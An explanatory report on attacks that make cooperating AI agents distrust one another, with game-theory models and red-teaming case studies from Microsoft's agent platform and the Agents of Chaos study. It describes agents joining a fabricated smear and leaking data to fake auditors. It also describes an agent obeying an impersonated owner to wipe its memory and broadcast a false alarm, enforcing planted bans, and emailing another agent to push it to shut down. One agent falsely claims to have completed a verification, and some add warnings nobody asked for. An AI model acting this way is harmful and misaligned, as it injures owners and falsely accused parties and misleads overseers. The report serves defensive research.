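# Attacks that sow distrust between cooperating AI agents

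## How an attacker can turn cooperating agents against each other

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, uses software tools and exchanges messages with other programs. It is usually built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two or more agents that make their own decisions and affect one another form a multi-agent system. One company may own all of them, as when a planning agent hands parts of a programming job to agents that write, test and review code. In other systems, each agent has its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. For example, a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's, or two assistants look for an hour when both their users are free. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists trading, market research, scheduling and network defence among the uses of multi-agent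 systems.

An attack on trust is an action meant to make cooperating agents trust each other less than the facts warrant, so that they stop cooperating even though they would do well together. The attacker doesn't have to defeat any individual agent to do this.

"Trust" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. An agent trusts a message when it acts on the message without further checks.

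### What cooperating agents rely on

Agents cooperate because together they can achieve more than each could alone. But each usually has to act before it can check what the others have done. For example, a seller's agent may ship goods before the payment clears, or a coding agent may build on a function that another agent claims to have tested. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that when a better outcome needs joint action, everyone loses something if the others cannot count on one party to do its part, whether because of bad incentives or incompetence.

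An agent's most basic need is to know who it is dealing with, since a promise means little if anyone could have sent it. An attacker can exploit this need by spoofing, which means sending a message under another party's identity. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released with industry partners so that agents from different vendors can communicate, agents introduce themselves with "agent cards". Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that receiving agents typically treat these cards as trusted data, and that the protocol leaves developers to implement its security features correctly. The protocol is also vulnerable to name-spoofing, in which an impostor uses a legitimate-looking name.

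A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the claims in it may still be false.

To judge whether to trust a sender, an agent needs some record of how the sender has behaved before, either from its own experience or from other agents' reports. Language models can read such records fairly well. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick the most reliable of four peers from a history of interactions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, most models picked correctly more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, small models picked correctly between 40% and 52.5% of the time, still above the 25% expected from guessing. But a model that follows the record closely will also follow one that someone has falsified.

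Finally, each agent's good conduct depends on what it expects of the other. A partner that expects to trade again next week has a reason to behave well today.

How firm a basis agents have for trusting each other depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases. Inside one organisation, trust rests on the operator knowing where each agent came from. Between organisations that have signed a common agreement, it rests on the terms that bind them. On the open internet, an agent can judge another only by its behaviour, which is easy to fake.

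### Over-trust and misplaced distrust

An agent can misjudge its peers in two ways. Over-trust means acting on a peer's message without the checks the risk calls for, so the agent ends up obeying a malicious peer. Misplaced distrust means shunning an honest peer.

Most published attacks exploit agents that trust each other too much. In a "prompt infection", for example, an attacker plants instructions in text that one agent reads, and the agent both carries them out and passes them on to the next. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary cut the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. Dividing a task among agents can also help an attacker. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful browser tasks to a single agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, and it completed 10%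 of them. When a coordinating agent split the same tasks among four specialists, the system completed 31%, because each specialist received a harmless-looking step from another agent and carried it out.

Misplaced distrust is harder to detect than misplaced trust. No data leaks and no harmful command runs. The loss is a sale that did not happen or a vote that failed, and a refusal looks like caution in the logs. This may be partly why researchers have studied it less. The defences they have built also tend to give agents more reasons to doubt one another. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) covers infected agents, malicious members and the spread of false information, and its remedies include labels on messages from other agents, inspectors, and debates meant to expose falsehoods. Such defences make sense against an infection but may do harm when the attacker wants agents to doubt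 one another.

A single attack can exploit over-trust to create misplaced distrust. Suppose agents A, B and C work together, and an attacker posing as a monitoring tool tells A that C is leaking their data. A accepts the message without checking it (over-trust) and cuts C off (misplaced distrust). If A then warns B, the smear comes from an honest agent with a good record. Bad-mouthing, which means filing false negative reports to lower an honest agent's reputation, works this way. One example is a smear campaign on Microsoft's internal agent platform.

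Smears do not always succeed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a population of language-model agents that gossip about one another's conduct. The experimenters added two colluding attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the honest agents. With most models the honest agents still came out ahead, because they compared reports and discounted the invented ones. But these attackers cheated in every round, which gave the honest agents evidence against them. A smearer that otherwise behaved well would be harder to catch.

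### The attacker's positions and aims

An attacker's options depend on its position in the network of agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat this position as one dimension of any threat, along with the "influence radius", which is how far the effects of the attacker's actions spread from one agent to the next.

An attacker outside the team can only leave text where agents will read it. Attackers already do this often. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

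An attacker on the channel between agents can alter, delay, replay or forge their messages. Good cryptography stops much of this when developers use it properly.

A compromised member is harder to deal with because it has a genuine identity and perhaps a long, honest history. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying and telling different peers different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. An attack may have corrupted the member, or someone may have planted it from the start. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a market with planted saboteurs, whose success is measured only by how much the honest traders lose.

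In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent participants. It works against anything that relies on counting participants, such as votes, ratings and endorsements. Identities can be very easy to create. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. One person may run many agents honestly, so the figure does not measure fraud, but it does show that a large number of agents is weak evidence of many independent participants.

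An attacker has three possible aims: to isolate a particular agent, perhaps a competitor's; to stall the group so that it decides nothing; or to make partners defect, that is, choose the uncooperative action against each other.

| Position | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Posts on a public forum that a supplier's agent leaks customer data | Isolate one agent |
| On the channel | Changes "I will cooperate" to "I will not" in transit | Make partners defect |
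| Compromised member | Tells half the group "yes" and the other half "no" | Stall the group |
| Many fake members | Fifty invented buyers complain about one honest seller | Isolate one agent |

The pairings are only examples, since any position can serve any aim and attackers can combine positions. Security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which one adversary coordinates all compromised members.

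### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory explains why an attacker can often achieve the third aim. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but greed or fear gives each participant a reason not to. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your partner's. The values are conventional, and only their ranking matters for a single round.

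| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

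Repetition can sustain cooperation. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns an expected total of 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when *d* is one half or more.

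An attacker can exploit this arrangement in two ways. One is to persuade a player that the relationship is about to end, which pushes that player's estimate of *d* below one half. The other is to forge a single betrayal. Under the same rule that kept them cooperating, the players then turn against each other permanently, and each has what looks like proof that the other started it.

More forgiving rules limit the damage, and a short memory can work like a forgiving rule. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found in experiments that longer recall eroded cooperation among language-model agents. In a three-player game about contributing to a common good, an agent with a short memory kept trying to cooperate even when both of its partners had long memories.

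The stag hunt has a different structure. Hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If your partner hunts the stag, your best choice is to hunt it too. The only reason to take the hare is fear that your partner won't turn up. If you think your partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 5*p* to you on average and the hare is worth 3, so you should hunt stag only if *p* exceeds 0.6. An attacker who persuades you to lower your estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 can therefore end the cooperation without changing anyone's payoffs or intentions.

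Larger groups are more fragile. If the stag takes four hunters, you might judge the other three separately and give each a probability *p* of turning up. All three must turn up, so *p*³ has to exceed 0.6, which means *p* must be above about 0.84. A little doubt about all three, or serious doubt about one, is enough to stop the hunt.

If the hunters promise each other to come, their promises are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. (Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for bluffing in negotiations; the older sense also covers honest messages.) In the prisoner's dilemma, players have little reason to believe cheap talk, because a player who plans to defect gains if the other cooperates. They have more reason to believe it in the stag hunt, because a hunter who plans to take the hare gets 3 whether or not the other comes, and so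 gains nothing by lying.

An attacker who benefits from other people's losses has much to gain from turning cooperating agents against each other. In one trial in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents played a stag hunt, in which hunting stag succeeded only if all four did it. The experimenters had programmed one agent to always announce "stag" but hunt hare. In the first round, it earned 3 and the honest agents earned nothing. In the second, all four again said they would cooperate. An honest agent running on the language model Mixtral recalled the betrayal, judged that the liar would probably repeat it, and reasoned that hunting stag risked another zero.

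That agent had correctly identified the liar and was right to distrust it. But under the rules, the honest agents could not hunt without the fourth, so they lost one another's cooperation as well. This is an example of induced defection, in which an honest agent defects because an attacker has led it to expect betrayal.

### Attacks on trust in research on multi-agent risk

Hammond and colleagues' report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, is the broadest survey of the field. They sort failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should not, as in price-fixing). They also name seven risk factors, including "commitment and trust" and "multi-agent security".

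Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may by default earn little trust from anyone, because they can persuade, deceive and hide their activities, and their owners can easily create and delete them. One remedy is the credible commitment, in which an agent binds itself so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. However, this ability also makes threats credible, which helps agents commit extortion. Hammond and colleagues also favour unique agent identifiers, on which others could build reputation systems.

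They discuss deliberate attacks on cooperation in several places in their report. They describe "brigading", in which teams of bots or people work together to vote down harmless content, and false-flag attacks, which weak authentication makes easier. They also briefly mention attempts to thwart cooperation in a list of ways to attack agents. More generally, they warn that cooperation depends on being able to detect hostile acts and then avoid or punish whoever committed them, and that undetectable attacks could quickly destabilise it.

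Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' central claim is that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They describe colluding agents that manipulate reputation systems, dominate votes, stall consensus and erode the trust that large-scale cooperation depends on. They also warn that attempts to trace an attack to its source may mistake benign agents for malicious ones, so the defence itself can create misplaced distrust.

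Both works are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they are common. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they aim to describe threats that the structure of these systems allows but that few people have yet seen in practice. Neither work treats attacks on trust as a separate category.

### The price of suspicion

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out a flaw in the obvious defence of making agents more suspicious. If every agent chose the best response to the possibility that any teammate might secretly be malicious, it's likely that none would cooperate, and the attacker would have won without doing anything.

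Making agents less suspicious also creates a risk. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which more trust between agents improves their success at tasks but also steadily increases how much they expose. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a test of this effect. One agent plays a company manager who knows a warehouse password and is dining with a client whose cooperation the company needs. A second agent plays the client and tries to extract the secrets. The experimenters change one line of the manager's instructions, telling it to trust the client either very much or not at all.

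No rule avoids the problem, because a false warning can be identical, word for word, to a true one. For example, a shop's purchasing agent might receive a message from an unknown sender saying that thieves have taken over the bakery's agent and that its next invoice will carry their bank details. The shop has a rule to ignore any warning it cannot verify. That rule blocks a smear if a rival bakery invented the story, but if the story is true, the shop ignores a real alarm and pays the thieves.

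Suppose that paying the thieves would cost the shop 1,000 and that wrongly dropping the bakery for a week would cost 200. If a share *r* of such warnings is true, heeding them makes sense when 1,000*r* exceeds 200(1 − *r*), which happens when more than one warning in six is true. An attacker who sends more than five false warnings for every true one therefore makes it rational for the shop to ignore them all, even the true ones. Fake identities make it easy to send that many warnings. Reid and colleagues describe a related case in which many invented endorsers drown out a genuine warning about a dishonest trader.

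The shop could telephone the bakery. Checking works when there is time and someone to ask. But an agent that must check every claim before acting is slow and has little use for a newcomer nobody can vouch for. A good deal of cooperation starts with openness, the readiness to deal with new partners and to act on claims that cannot be fully checked, and such an agent gives that up.

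## A smear campaign on Microsoft's internal agent platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how researchers got dozens of AI agents to join in accusing an agent that had done nothing wrong. The attack took place on a closed platform inside the company, where more than 100 agents were already interacting. The researchers were red-teaming the platform, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses.

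### The platform

Every agent on the platform acted for a human, and some people had more than one agent. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it kept posting, trading and answering messages without a human prompt. By the time of the tests, the agents had been talking for weeks and had built reputations.

The agents could post on a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay one another in a platform currency and trade in a marketplace. They also voted each other's contributions up or down. An agent with a low score lost access to some of its tools and so could do less for its owner. The platform also limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts.

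### From one accusation to 299 comments

The researchers call the attacker Alice, the accuser Bob and the target Charlie. Alice never posted anything, but first manipulated Bob into falsely claiming on the forum that Charlie was behaving suspiciously. Alice then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add comments that seemed to confirm it. The upvotes and comments made the post more visible. More agents saw it, treated the claim as credible and repeated it, which made the post even more visible.

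The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. Bob wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each.

Some commenters made up evidence, such as the allegation that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". Microsoft Research does not explain why, but language models often produce plausible details that fit the conversation they are in. To an agent arriving later, such a comment looks like a second witness's report.

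One agent objected, calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its objection got more downvotes than upvotes. An agent with a low score could lose its tools, so defending Charlie was risky. A score that adds up votes also counts manipulated votes the same as fair ones.

Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the thread pointed to Alice. If the smear had failed, the damage would have fallen on Bob's reputation. (The attacker in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) took a more direct route and posed as an agent's owner to make it send out a defamatory email.)

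Another of Microsoft's tests shows how easily an attacker can stay hidden. In a short message, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the second agent's setup and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and nothing in the exchange from then on revealed that an attacker had prompted it. Within five messages, the second agent had disclosed its owner's medical schedule and preferred pharmacy. Elsewhere on the platform, agents passed fabricated security alerts on to their owners, so a smear could presumably reach people in the same way.

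### Why the others joined in

An agent doesn't have to be especially gullible to join a pile-on. Suppose each agent can inspect Charlie's record and reads it correctly 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence seem equally likely at the start. Two agents have accused Charlie, each apparently after checking the record for itself. A third agent checks the record and finds nothing wrong. Each accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.7/0.3, and the third agent's own reading multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The odds are now 7 to 3, or a 70% chance that Charlie is guilty, so the third agent sensibly sets aside what it saw and accuses Charlie too. A fourth agent that reasons the same way will join whatever it finds in the record, and from then on further accusations add no information.

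Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described versions of it in 1992. The calculation holds only if the first two accusers looked independently. If the third agent knew that Alice had prompted both, it would give their accusations no weight and put the chance of guilt at 30%.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models behave like this on a harmless task, recommending songs. Each agent saw 48 unfamiliar titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of agents worked without any information about the others. In 16 more populations, each of 720 agents, the agents could see how many recommendations every song had already received, and in half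 of these populations the list put the most popular songs first.

Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who had judged alone did. In the human experiment on which the researchers based their design, popularity drifted back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models did not consistently recover in this way. Models that reason step by step before answering herded much less on the whole, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when popular songs were at the top.

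These agents exchanged no messages and had no reason to distrust anybody, so the experiment supports only one part of the explanation for the smear, the role of visible counts. Even that part is open to dispute. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of experiments on simulated societies, re-examined an earlier test in which a model read a summary of its peers' answers. The critics argue that advanced models recognise this set-up from classic psychology experiments and respond accordingly. When they replaced the summary with a round-table discussion, the herding shrank and in some versions disappeared.

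A forum with votes has both features, since agents talk to each other and see a running vote tally. The smear campaign on Microsoft's platform shows that a pile-on can happen on such a forum, but not how much the tally contributed.

### Three fake auditors

A cautious agent might check a claim with someone else before acting on it. In a test they call manufactured consensus, Microsoft's researchers attacked this habit too, this time to extract private information.

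The campaign was a small Sybil attack. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the ordinary sign-up. Each agent wrote to the victim about the same fictitious audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story, so if the victim asked one of them, the attacker would be the one answering.

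Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds, which might have seemed odd, but replied with a report that named five agents it had been corresponding with and summarised each conversation, with timestamps and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its past interactions. A third added text supplied by the attacker to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that govern an agent's behaviour. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs contained no record of this.

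Asking a second source helps only if the first source did not choose it, and the victims relied on auditors that the first source had chosen. The same three auditors could also have falsely confirmed that an honest agent had failed its audit, though the researchers do not report trying this.

### Agents that resisted

Some agents refused because they did not accept agreement among strangers as proof. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". Microsoft Research does not say how many agents refused or which models they ran on, so it is unclear from their refusals whether newer models are harder to fool.

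A few agents also developed security habits that nobody had asked for. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content on the platform, although its instructions only told it in general terms to protect its owner's private data. After the researchers' attacks set off a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted its norms before they were first attacked.

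There are signs of something similar on Moltbook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. About 18% of the posts contained language urging other agents to do something, and replies to those posts warned against risky behaviour more often than replies to other posts did. But the researchers sorted posts and replies by keywords such as "run" and "unsafe", so they could not determine whether a warning was justified or whether any agent heeded it.

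This result is encouraging, but the manifesto and Bob's accusation spread in the same way, through agents posting, voting for and repeating them. Bob's post even took the form of a security warning. An agent that picks up a sensible norm from a popular post has usually checked it no more carefully than one that picks up a lie.

The content does matter somewhat, because an accusation cuts off a particular agent, while advice to guard private data singles nobody out and does little harm if the danger is imaginary. Even so, constant general warnings can make all the agents trust each other less, and as the stag hunt shows, a modest drop in trust can be enough to end cooperation.

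### How far the evidence goes

The Microsoft tests have a major advantage over most experiments in this field because the agents had real owners, long histories and working tools, and the researchers did not have to script how the other agents reacted.

They are also case studies from a single company's platform. Microsoft Research describes one smear and does not say how many it attempted, so its success rate is unknown. The researchers also did not report a control condition, which would have been a run without the manipulation. Agents on this forum may have joined in on any dramatic post, true or false. To test this, the researchers would have needed to post a similar accusation without the nudges, and a true one with them.

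*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with a controlled experiment on a different kind of falsehood. The researchers gave ten models 540 invented claims, each placing a fictitious thing in some category. When asked directly, no model accepted more than 9.1% of them. The researchers then put five honest agents in a network with one agent that promoted the claim in messages and in articles the others could search. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted the claim in between 34% and 96% of their verdicts, depending on the model and the network's layout. GPT-5.5, one of the more resistant models, went from 2.6% to about 50%. So how a model responds to false claims on its own is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, though believing in a fictitious product is easier than believing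 that a known colleague is a spy.

Microsoft Research documents the smear's immediate success well, but not its effect on cooperation. It reports no lasting damage to Charlie's standing, but gives no sign of having looked for any. It doesn't give Charlie's score before and after the smear or say whether other agents kept trading with Charlie.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that such damage could last. In tests with two small models, they removed the promoter halfway through and let the honest agents continue. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. The agents could still find the old articles and had kept their memories. If accusations work the same way, Charlie's reputation would not recover on its own after Alice stopped.

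The mix of models is another difficulty, because the account of the smear doesn't break down the 42 commenters by model. GPT-4o was already old when Microsoft published its findings, and newer models have since overtaken the GPT-5 variants too. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, states that even GPT-5 struggled on the network. Its evidence is the "worm" from the same series of tests, a message that told each agent to hand over its owner's wallet data and forward the instructions. The follow-up says the worm passed through more than 100 agents, but the original account, which is probably more reliable, reports six agents and more than 100 calls to the models.

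### Microsoft's proposed safeguards and what they would slow

Microsoft Research proposes many safeguards but reports no tests of them. Most slow the spread of information or record where it came from, and some would have done much more against the smear than others.

One group of defenses limits spread. A hop limit caps how many times agents may pass a message along, and a rate limit caps how much each agent may send. Microsoft Research also suggests adding friction to posts that spread fast and quarantining suspected outbreaks. Such limits stopped the worm, which circulated for more than twelve minutes until the agents ran out of permitted actions. A hop limit would have done little for Charlie, because a forum post reaches everyone in one hop. A cap of five comments per agent in any thread would have removed 103 of Bob's 108, but it would also have kept Charlie and any genuine witness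 from replying more than five times. Quarantine would delay true alarms most of all, because important ones also spread fast.

Limiting contact can also make agents less accurate, as Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) show with a simple model in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. Suppose an agent judging alone is right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, it has to hear from 16 others who judge independently. But every contact is also a path for errors. Suppose an agent repeating an error exposes each contact to it 0.12 times on average before somebody corrects it, and a third of exposures convince the contact. With 16 contacts, the agent then passes the error to 16 × 0.12 × ⅓ = 0.64 others on average, and the error dies out. If two thirds of exposures convince, the figure is 1.28 and the error spreads. No network in the model can then both reach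 90% accuracy and stop the error, because cutting enough contacts to stop it leaves agents with too few opinions to compare.

If each agent instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, the number of contacts has no effect on whether an error starts to multiply. For direct messages, this favours limiting how much an agent sends over limiting whom it may talk to. Limiting how much an agent sends helps less on a forum, where one comment reaches every reader.

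Other safeguards concern identity, including protection against Sybil attacks and independence checks, which test whether apparently separate sources really are separate. Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified human in a way that other agents can see. On Microsoft's platform, that would have exposed the three auditors as one person's agents. But it would slow the acceptance of newcomers, and on the open internet many honest agents have no one to issue them a credential. The agents that joined in against Charlie lacked independent evidence but needed no false identities, so tying them to verified humans would not have exposed the smear.

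Tracing that requires a record of claims as well as senders. Microsoft Research proposes logs that show which agent told what to whom. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a strict version, a software layer that intercepts every message between agents, breaks it into separate claims and records the history of each. New claims count as untrusted until the system confirms them or an outside tool verifies them. Such a record could have shown that the case against Charlie led back to Bob's post and unsupported comments. But every message has to wait for screening, and even a true warning from the first agent to notice a danger starts out untrusted. Owners may also object to a complete log of what their agents say in private.

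Microsoft Research also wants agents to demand a stated reason before they act, and to give a claim no extra credit just because several peers repeat it. It wants developers to train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input. This would slow every request, including the routine ones that make up most of an agent's work. Just telling agents to be careful may not achieve much. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence reduced acceptance of the invented claims from 84% to 80%. A correction that the platform sent to every honest agent after the promoter had gone brought acceptance down to 28%.

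Microsoft Research also asks for a reliable way for humans to intervene, which could be used, for example, to send a correction to the whole platform. Somebody would first have to establish that Charlie was innocent, and the thread would keep growing in the meantime. If agents believed every message from the official channel, attackers would also have a strong reason to forge one.

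## Impersonation and defamation in the Agents of Chaos experiment

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to trick six AI agents that had email accounts, lasting memories and access to a chat server. *Agents of Chaos*, the report by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes 16 cases. Several depend on whether an agent correctly identifies who is talking to it. In one, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and had it spread a false accusation. In another, a researcher tried to turn two agents against their real owner.

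### The agents and their owners

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a memory, tools and a connection to messaging services. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual computer and talked to people and other agents on Discord, a group chat service. Four agents, including Ash, used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both.

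Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and had the final say over what it did. The agent's written instructions identified its owner, but the agent had to work out for itself whether a particular message came from that person.

Ash deferred to its owner, Chris, so anyone who could pass for Chris would have had the same influence over it. In one case, Ash had published a researcher's name without permission, and the researcher pressed it to leave the chat server as amends. Ash agreed and stopped answering other users. After more than an hour, Chris wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately said it would stay.

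The researchers wanted to find out which attacks were possible, which takes only one success per attack. They didn't try to measure how often attacks succeed, and they didn't record every failed attempt. The cases also don't show which model is safer, because the researchers tried different attacks on different agents. Ash faced the impersonations of Chris, while Doug and Mira faced the attempt to turn them against their owner.

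### A copied name in a new channel

Discord users have a display name, which they can change, and a permanent user ID. The attacker first asked Ash repeatedly for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The attacker then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID did not match and refused again.

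Still using the name "Chris", the attacker opened a new private channel with Ash, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had formed. Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, mistook the attacker for its owner and began preparing to shut down. It also followed instructions to wipe the files that held its memory, settings and records of the people it had dealt with, and it reassigned administrative access. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a record of the agents' file edits, shows that Ash took the name "Amber" and, under the attacker's control, rewrote its main memory file twice, ten minutes apart. It became Ash again only in a separate recovery session.

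Suspicion did not carry over between sessions because a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next on its own. OpenClaw saves text files and makes them available in later sessions, but the agent loses whatever it did not write down. When another researcher asked Ash about a chat from the night before, it replied, "I wake up fresh each session". The researcher pasted in a transcript, and Ash accepted it without checking. The transcript was genuine, but an attacker could just as easily have supplied a doctored one.

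The ID check probably failed for the same reason. In the first channel, Ash could see that the new "Chris" had the same ID as the person it had just turned away, but in the private channel it had no earlier message to compare. The existence of a private channel was not evidence of authority either. OpenClaw's documentation describes the key that identifies a session as "a routing selector, not an authorization token", meaning it determines where messages go but gives nobody authority.

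The attacker escaped a bad reputation just by moving to another channel under the same account, without the new identity this usually requires.

The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. The agent could then check the ID of anyone claiming to be Chris, in any channel, with almost no inconvenience to honest users. But this remedy is specific to Discord, and an agent that also uses email and other services would need an equivalent for each. Digital signatures could work across services if someone issued and protected the keys.

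Another remedy would be to save every suspicion to memory. That would have warned Ash about this attacker, but it would also preserve false suspicions. A smear saved to an agent's memory would then count against its victim in every later conversation.

### A false alarm to every contact

Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found the private-channel method, which others could then reuse. On 19 February, after the main two-week study had ended, Shapira used it to pose as Chris. Shapira told Ash that there was an emergency and that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the accusation did not target a real person. Shapira instructed Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the danger on Moltbook.

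Ash sent the warning to everyone on its mailing list and to others. According to a label on the session log, it contacted at least 52 agents. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the platform had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants in the research had asked Shapira about the message.

*Agents of Chaos* reports no other reaction, so it is unclear whether any agent believed or repeated the accusation. The case shows how quickly an agent can spread a lie among its contacts, but not whether the lie would make them shun anyone. The attack also took less work than the smear on Microsoft's platform, because an attacker posing as the owner could simply order the broadcast, while the attacker on Microsoft's platform had to nudge several agents to start a pile-on.

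Ash had refused a similar request during the main study. A researcher who was not posing as its owner asked it to publish a fake system update on Moltbook, with encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address and spread a false report that a server was about to lose its data. Ash decoded the instructions and refused to publish them. The researcher then tried putting the instructions in an image, issuing fake configuration commands and using tags to claim special privileges. Ash refused more than 14 variations of the request and remarked that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

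A display name is also a claim to authority that anyone can type, yet Ash accepted one. It had refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even though Shapira presented the exercise as harmless. So it recognised forgery when asked to commit it but missed a forged identity used against it. The comparison with the encoded message is only suggestive, because such a message looks more suspicious than a plain warning from one's owner.

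Agents can also make unjustified accusations without any attacker. Early in the study, Shapira gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. Shapira approved this twice, and Ash wiped its local email setup. After Ash described the episode on Moltbook, an agent from outside the lab put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, claiming that Ash had accessed and deleted the password without authorisation. Chris had not authorised the reset, but Shapira, who had given Ash the password, had asked for it.

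### A planted list of banned members

Another researcher got Ash to act on false accusations without pretending to be anyone else. The researcher proposed that the two of them write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file so it could consult the rules in later sessions. But the document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text, where the researcher could keep editing it without Ash noticing.

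The researcher added a table of "banned members", with alleged offences such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce the bans as the server's owner. Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira, without giving them a chance to respond first. The accused were humans, but the table could have listed agents too.

Other additions were holidays that required certain behavior from Ash. On "Agents' Security Test Day", it was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. According to a label on the log, Ash sent six manipulative emails to one of them, Flux. The researchers describe these as attempts and do not report that Flux shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained the rules, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. If Jarvis had adopted the constitution, the researcher could have influenced both agents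 by editing one file.

Ash acted on unjustified accusations here because it had stored a link to a document that someone else controlled. Earlier, in the private channel, it had lost a justified suspicion because it had not stored it. To avoid both errors, an agent would have to record where each stored claim came from and who can change it.

Ash refused about half the time when the researcher reminded it to follow the constitution. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the entry, sometimes in response to Ash's reasons, and Ash eventually complied in every case. An agent that refuses half of all attempts gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of five refusals in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often. An agent could withhold its reasons, but then an honest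 person with a badly worded request would not know how to fix it.

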